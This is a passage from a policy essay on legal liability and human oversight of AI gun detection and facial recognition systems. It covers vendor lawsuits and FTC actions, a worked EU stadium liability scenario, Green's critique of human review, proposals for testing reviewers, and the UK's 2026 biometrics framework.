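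Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), a column by a lawyer who has represented security companies, suggests that the failure-to-warn claim could matter most. A vendor can be liable even when its software works as designed, if the buyer did not know how much the software depended on lighting, distance and camera position.

Henin also relies on Omnilert's advertising. According to Futurism, the advertising promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired", and claimed that such software could have reduced or prevented the 2018 school massacre in Parkland, Florida. After the Nashville shooting, the company reportedly removed references to reliability and added a warning about false alerts. A jury may not hear about this change, because American courts generally do not admit later improvements as proof of earlier fault.

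Even if the advertising was misleading, Henin will have to show that it contributed to his injury. Omnilert understands that the student kept the gun hidden until the shooting. If so, even an immediate alert would have given people in the cafeteria almost no time, because a person still had to check it. Henin may find it easier to argue that the advertising led the school system to buy this software instead of something that could have found a hidden gun, such as metal detectors.

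Omnilert also faces a negligence claim from the four students in the Kenwood false alarm, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. Courts may therefore have to judge the same company for raising too few alerts and too many. Compensation law could push vendors to raise too many alerts, because a missed gun can cause deaths while most false alarms cause no physical injury. The EU's new directive has the same imbalance and reinforces it by telling courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so.

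### False advertising

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a vendor without waiting for an injured person to sue. In November 2024, it accused Evolv, which sells AI-based entrance scanners to schools, of deceiving customers about how reliably the scanners detected weapons. One example it gave was a 2022 stabbing in Utica, New York, by a student who had carried a hunting knife in his backpack through the scanners.

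Undark reports that the settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. That option was useful to the schools because a company's own terms seldom let a disappointed customer leave early. The stabbing victim separately sued Evolv, a contractor, the city and the school district. WPLN News reports that the Nashville school system added Evolv's scanners after its own shooting.

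A week after the Evolv case, the FTC took similar action against IntelliVision, a vendor of facial recognition software. The company had advertised its software as free of racial and gender bias, and the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for this. Like Evolv, the company agreed to stop making such claims.

This kind of enforcement works best against a vendor that promises too much. A vendor that advertises modestly and prints a disclaimer on every result is much harder to accuse of deception, even if its software performs no better.

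### Who controls how people use the software?

Vendors most often argue, as Omnilert did in Nashville, that they supply a tool and cannot control what customers do with it. This is often true. Clearview could not have checked whether Angela Lipps was in Tennessee at the time of the bank fraud, and the company that supplied Fargo's neighbours with software did not write the warrant. A vendor cannot tell that a police force has put the wrong photograph on its watchlist. If vendors had to pay for every such mistake, they would raise their prices or stop selling to the police, and operators would have less reason to be careful.

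Vendors control how their product presents a match, including whether it shows a label such as "same", a percentage or a warning that the image is poor. Research suggests that this presentation affects what people decide. In an experiment by Howard and colleagues, a "same" label made volunteers more willing to accept false matches. Vendors usually write the training material as well.

Vendors also decide how the software balances false alerts against missed ones. Omnilert's policy of sending reviewers anything that could be a firearm is reasonable for a school, but the company knows that reviewers will see mostly harmless objects as a result. The operator can also help design the system. Baltimore County's school system had configured who received the alerts, according to the Kenwood students' complaint as reported by IBTimes UK.

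A vendor's responsibility for an error is clearest when the error comes from a default setting. In 2018, the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. That was a fair criticism of the test, but Amazon had chosen the default and could expect some customers never to change it.

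A vendor's control depends partly on how it sells the product. If it runs the software as an online service, it can monitor searches, require a case number, reject blurred pictures or close the account of a customer that ignores the rules. A vendor that only installs the software on a police force's computers has fewer ways to intervene. A court or regulator should therefore ask what the vendor in question could have changed and at what cost, and be wary of a general claim that it cannot control its customers.

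### One wrongful stop with four possible causes

Suppose that in 2028 guards at a stadium in the EU hold a visitor for an hour because facial recognition has wrongly matched him with a banned fan. He is unhurt. The stadium bought the system that year and has a lawful basis for scanning faces. The vendor runs the matching as the stadium's data processor, and their contract has a liability cap and an indemnity like Amazon's. The table shows who would probably have to answer for the error, depending on its cause.

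| Cause | AI Act | GDPR | Contract | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's default threshold is too low | Vendor, if the accuracy is inadequate or the instructions are misleading | Stadium; vendor only if it broke its duties as a processor | Vendor, up to the cap, if it broke a promise about accuracy; otherwise the stadium bears the loss | Nobody; the vendor if the visitor had been injured and the setting made the product defective |
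| The stadium lowers the threshold | Stadium, either as operator or as the new vendor | Stadium | Stadium, which may also have to cover the vendor's losses | Nobody; possibly the vendor if he had been injured |
| The watchlist has the visitor's photograph under the banned fan's name | Possibly the stadium; otherwise nobody | Stadium, or whoever runs a shared list | Stadium | Nobody, even if he had been injured |
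| Reviewers ignore a visible difference | Stadium, if it chose or trained them badly; otherwise nobody | Stadium, if the mistake made its use of his data unlawful | Stadium | Nobody; the vendor if he had been injured and a defect caused the false match |

The visitor can probably also sue the stadium under national law if its guards had no right to hold him. That claim does not depend on what caused the error, so the stadium is the obvious target in every case. Claiming from the vendor is much harder, even if the cause was the default threshold, the setting the vendor controls most. A regulator could fine the vendor, but to claim from it the visitor would have to prove that it was at fault under national law or breached its duties as a processor.

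If the stadium lowered the threshold and the visitor was injured, the vendor might still be liable. Under the directive, a change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. No court has yet interpreted this provision, but one could find that a vendor consents to any setting its menu offers. Vendors would then have a strong reason to remove unsafe settings.

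If a watchlist contains the wrong person's photograph and that person visits, the software will correctly match the two pictures, and careful reviewers would confirm the match. The AI Act makes operators responsible for the relevance of "input data" that they control. The Act's definition of the term seems broad enough to include a watchlist, but Article 12 mentions the reference database separately from the input data checked against it. If a court followed that distinction, the Act's duty on input data would not cover the mistake. The GDPR is a better basis for a claim, because it requires controllers to keep personal data accurate.

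Two trained and competent reviewers may both make an honest mistake and overlook a visible difference, as volunteers often did with close lookalikes. The AI Act requires the stadium to use suitable reviewers but does not require it to guarantee that they are right, so there may have been no breach of the Act.

The visitor would first have to find out which of these causes applied to him. From December 2027, Article 86 of the AI Act should let him ask the stadium to explain the system's role in the decision. The directive's disclosure rules would not help him, because they apply only to people claiming a kind of harm that the directive covers. To distinguish between the first two causes, he would also need to know the threshold in force that day, which the system does not have to log.

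## What would make human oversight work better?

The AI Act, Britain's test of meaningful involvement and most police policies assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people do this badly and that rules relying on them to do it make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 laws and other policy documents, of which twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

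### Why human review may make things worse

People often follow an algorithm's advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Green cites American judges who frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In experiments, explaining the software's reasoning did not help people use it better and sometimes made them trust its errors more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Green also sees a contradiction in buying software that outperforms an agency's staff and then asking those staff to spot its mistakes.

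Green thinks a required human check also changes how organisations behave. Officials can adopt a system they would otherwise consider too unreliable, and blame the reviewer when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief said facial recognition had not failed and called the investigation "horrible". Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, because they chose a system with known weaknesses in recognising Black faces for the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

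British police chiefs' handling of the national database supports this part of his argument. They restored a lower threshold in 2024 despite knowing about the software's bias, and the Home Office defended the system by pointing to its trained reviewers. But a lower threshold can cancel the whole benefit of human review. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, for example, lowering the Met's threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 more than quadrupled false matches. If reviewers then approved one in five of those false matches, about as many would get through as at 0.60 with no reviewer.

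### Approval before use

Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show in a written report that the system does not cross a "red line" by violating basic rights, that it is reliable enough for the decision, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on human discretion. If the agency wanted people to check the output, it would have to test how well they do this, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would review the report, and the agency could not use the system without approval. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's permission for new surveillance technology after a public meeting. He believes police facial recognition would cross the red line and should be banned.

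Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they think organisations can design it better. Their definition of oversight includes work that Green's leaves out, such as monitoring results over time and enforcing rules, so it covers much of the alternative he proposes. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an imperfect reviewer can still be worth having.

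Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when making the decision. A face match is already right or wrong, and an officer can often find out which. Green does cite Fussey and Murray's observations of London officers, who believed too many live face-match alerts, but those officers also rejected some, which probably spared some people a wrongful stop.

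Advance approval has its own weaknesses. Detroit's civilian police board approved a facial recognition policy in 2019, and police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. But an assessment can stop a project that reviewers would never have questioned. Biometric Update reports that Merseyside Police have held back from using facial recognition because a data protection assessment found about 300,000 custody photographs overdue for deletion.

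### Evidence before an arrest

Requiring independent evidence before an arrest is probably the most useful reform for retrospective searches, because it does not depend on anyone's skill at recognising faces. As a hypothetical example, suppose a search has produced a man who is 10% likely to be the culprit. A witness who picks him from a line-up adds little evidence. But if a guilty man's phone would be near the scene 80% of the time, and an innocent man's 1% of the time, finding his phone there raises the chance of guilt to about 90%, and not finding it lowers the chance to about 2%. A single fact unrelated to appearance can therefore be more informative than several people's comparisons of the same two pictures.

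The evidence for the rule is that basic checks could have prevented most of the wrongful arrests on the Washington Post's list. No one seems to have published a comparison of arrests before and after a department adopted the rule. Detroit could provide one, since it accepted a version of the rule in its 2024 settlement.

The rule slows investigations, and some guilty people will stay free because the only evidence is a face on a video. It works only if it also excludes identifications that began with the match. On the street, the nearest equivalent is for officers to compare a person's details with the watchlist entry before detaining them.

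### Judging the faces first

Reviewers who see the software's answer tend to accept a weaker resemblance as a match. Green suggests asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which some experiments have found to help. Hiding only the similarity score would achieve less, because scores made little difference to accuracy in the face-matching experiments. A sensible compromise is to record the reviewer's first answer, then show the score and record any change.

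Reviewers still know that the software found a match, because they see only the pairs of images it matched. The operator can make them less sure by mixing in pairs that the software did not match. The Met averaged fewer than six alerts a day in the year to September 2025, so adding one such pair for each alert would take a control-room reviewer only minutes a day. This would be much harder for an officer on the street while the suspect is walking away. The Met would also need pictures for these pairs, preferably of volunteers, because it deletes the biometric data of people who do not trigger an alert.

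Software could shuffle the faces in a candidate list and hide their ranking. The analyst would then have to look through the whole list even when the software had ranked the right person first, so a search that returns hundreds of faces would take far longer to review.

### Test alerts with known answers

Accurate software produces too few false alerts to measure how well reviewers catch them. The Met recorded 10 in a year. If reviewers accept about a fifth of false matches, a sample of that size could put the rate anywhere from near zero to about half. Adding a hundred known false matches a year as tests, roughly two a week, would narrow the estimate to about eight percentage points either side. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags.

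Tests would also let reviewers learn whether they were right, which the passport officers in Sydney rarely did. The tests must include true matches, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. The false matches should be mistakes the software makes, because randomly chosen strangers would be too easy to tell apart.

Test photographs would add little work for reviewers. If Queensland added enough to equal 1% of the vendor's daily queue, reviewers would have about 74 more to check each day, which would take 12 minutes at ten seconds each. The greater risk is that somebody acts on a test as if it were real. The Kenwood incident shows why a school should not send a test picture of a gun to anyone who can call the police. Reviewers may also learn to recognise tests and be careful only with those.

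### Why a rejection rate proves little

How often reviewers reject alerts depends on how many alerts are wrong as well as on how good the reviewers are, so publishing the rejection rate is not enough to show whether they take the job seriously. The table shows four invented teams that each reject 100 of 1,000 alerts.

| Team | False alerts in the queue | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected | False alerts approved |
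|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects one alert in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Finds a third of the errors made by poor software | 300 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Finds every error made by good software but is overcautious | 5 | 5 | 95 | 0 |

All four would report a rejection rate of 10%. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because the software may be excellent or the reviewers may approve everything. Green points out that European guidance treats constant agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. A force that took this too literally could encourage its staff to reject correct alerts, and some of the people they let go would be dangerous.

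The rejection rate is informative when read alongside test results and a count of errors discovered later. A sudden change in the rate can also show that a camera, a threshold or a team has changed. Green suggests checking rejections for racial disparities, to see whether reviewers give some people the benefit of the doubt more often than others. Publishing these figures would take little work for an operator that already kept the records, but the rate would become worthless if ministers or managers set a target for it.

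### Records and a responsible person

Logs should show the pictures, score, threshold and warnings each person received, and who approved the match. In Robert Dillon's case, a log covering both police agencies could show where a warning about the poor image was missing. Logs also show which checks never took place, such as the supervisory reviews in New York.

In Britain, however, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed a duty on police to log their reasons for consulting or disclosing personal data. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, criticises the weaker logging rules in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*. Detailed logs do reduce privacy, because they keep pictures of innocent people for longer. An operator can limit this by keeping the full record only for alerts and deleting it by a set deadline unless someone complains. It also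 has to pay someone to read the logs.

Somebody must have the power to act on what the logs show. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight must be deliberately assigned to specific people, even when several organisations share it. For a gun detection system, one named official could decide who receives alerts, make sure cancellations reach the officers on their way, and suspend the system. The Western Australia Police Force already names a responsible officer for its cameras. No study has shown that naming a responsible official reduces errors, and the argument for it relies on failures such as Kenwood, where each organisation could blame another.

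A school official cannot give orders to the police, so the organisations would have to agree in advance that a cancellation stops the response unless an officer has separate evidence of danger. Without that agreement, the named owner would be easy to blame but unable to stop the response. The role also needs a senior person's time, which is hard to justify for a shop with two cameras but easy for a police force scanning millions of faces.

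### The UK's proposed watchdog

An operator that sets its own tests can also choose easy ones or keep the results to itself, which is a reason for outside oversight. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office long maintained that Britain already had a "comprehensive" framework, despite calls for regulation from two former biometrics commissioners, an independent legal review and several parliamentary inquiries. In December 2025, it asked for views on a new law.

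The consultation closed on 12 February 2026 and received 13,845 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) gives only 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails. Campaign emails or unfinished forms might explain the difference. These totals do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond. The government also surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. It promised a response within 12 weeks in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), but responded about 38 weeks after the consultation closed.

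On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would create a statutory framework for police and other public bodies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes an independent body that would take over and expand the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), this body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Independent experts would have to test software for bias by age, sex and race. Police would have to follow a legal code of practice, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

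The law would also allow police to use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area. That condition may exclude very little, because with 17,000 people on a watchlist, an officer could believe this of almost any busy street in London. Its effect would depend on how specific the belief has to be.

As announced, the plan relies more on enforcement after a police force starts using the technology than on approval beforehand, which makes it weaker than Green's model. The bias test covers the software, but unbiased software can still send alerts to reviewers who make more mistakes with some groups than others. The Home Office's announcement does not mention testing reviewers, but the code of practice could easily add that requirement.

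The government plans to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill. The bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Until Parliament passes it, the watchdog has no powers and the existing rules apply.

### How others responded

Police figures welcomed the plan, at least in the statements the Home Office chose to publish. Al Murray, who directs the PoliceAI programme, said that clearer rules would help forces adopt the technology consistently. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, expected it to catch many more criminals with proper safeguards and a "real police officer" making the final decision. Green disputes Basu's confidence in that officer.

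William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, also supported the plan, particularly the single oversight body and its compliance powers. He had seen differences in practice between forces and thought national standards could reduce them. But he asked what the law would contain and what ministers would leave to the code, how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

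Immigration enforcement shows why the watchdog's remit matters. The Home Office wants to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", which can include people who have overstayed a visa but committed no crime. Its policy lists the commissioner among the outside overseers, but Webster, who holds that post, told Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him and that this use fell outside his remit, according to Biometric Update.

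The ICO (2026) responded to the consultation. When the consultation opened, the regulator emphasised that facial recognition "does not operate in a legal vacuum", as quoted in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, because data protection law covers it. That is true, but the ICO's own audits still found serious gaps in training and senior oversight. The ICO can already order an organisation to stop using personal data without a court injunction, so Webster wants clear coordination between it and the new watchdog.

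Facewatch welcomed rules for shops, and its chief executive, Nick Fisher, said he had feared a regulatory gap between police and private users, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*. A national code would probably help an established company reassure its customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of technology, said the code for businesses must be mandatory and that they should face a "very high bar" for scanning the public. Fraser Sampson, the former commissioner who is now a non-executive director at Facewatch, called for a full review of regulation and warned that having a regulator does not guarantee success.

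Big Brother Watch called the response "totally inadequate" because breaking a code may have few legal consequences. The existing surveillance camera code supports that complaint, since a breach does not by itself make anyone liable, although courts can take it into account. The group also objected that the government was expanding live facial recognition while admitting that the technology needed stronger safeguards. The Home Office is paying to triple the number of camera vans.

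### Should police stop using it?

Some opponents want a permanent ban because they object to the scanning itself. Privacy International (2026) asked the Home Office to prohibit live facial recognition and the phone apps that officers use to identify people they meet. In Big Brother Watch's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition*, Jasleen Chaggar argues that police treat every passer-by "as a suspect by default", contrary to the presumption of innocence. Better software or better reviewers would not answer this objection. Green adds that effective human oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose.

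A network of permanent cameras would make it harder for people to choose to walk down the street without being checked. The Met's defenders can reply that scanning is not an accusation, since the software deletes unmatched people's data within moments, but deleting the data does not restore that choice.

A moratorium is a temporary ban until Parliament sets rules, and a parliamentary committee called for one on live facial recognition in 2019. It would put pressure on ministers to finish the law, whereas police now benefit from expanding their use before the safeguards are in place. However, a ban would prevent correct identifications as well as mistaken ones. The legal academic Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, favours proportionate regulation, with general rules in an Act of Parliament and more detailed ones for each technology. JUSTICE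 (2026), a law reform charity, takes a position between the two and would prohibit use unless police met strict criteria set by law. It wants the rules to cover every public body engaged in law enforcement, including the tax authority.

Arrests are the main argument against a ban. The Met credits facial recognition with more than 3,000 arrests in two years, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. In Croydon, south London, a trial of fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, about one a day. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or their duty to notify police. The other 79 stops may have been useful checks, but they found no one breaking the rules.

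The argument for retrospective searches is also strong. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes how police matched footage of a man accused of trying to attack a woman with a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier. They arrested him within 48 hours, and he is now serving a life sentence. A ban limited to live cameras would not have prevented that arrest.

These figures show that the technology finds wanted people, but not how many of them police would have found anyway. They also don't show how many arrests led to a conviction, because the government keeps no central record. The Home Office also reports that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.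 Crime may have been falling elsewhere in London, more officers may have been on the street, or offenders may have moved to a neighbouring area.

A fairer test would be to choose at random which of several suitable hotspots get cameras, and to send the same number of officers to each. Police could then compare arrests, convictions, wrongful stops and crime, including in the surrounding streets. They would miss some arrests at the places without cameras, but Parliament would have much better evidence on whether the benefits justify scanning everyone. Chaggar would still object to the scanning, even if every arrest led to a conviction.
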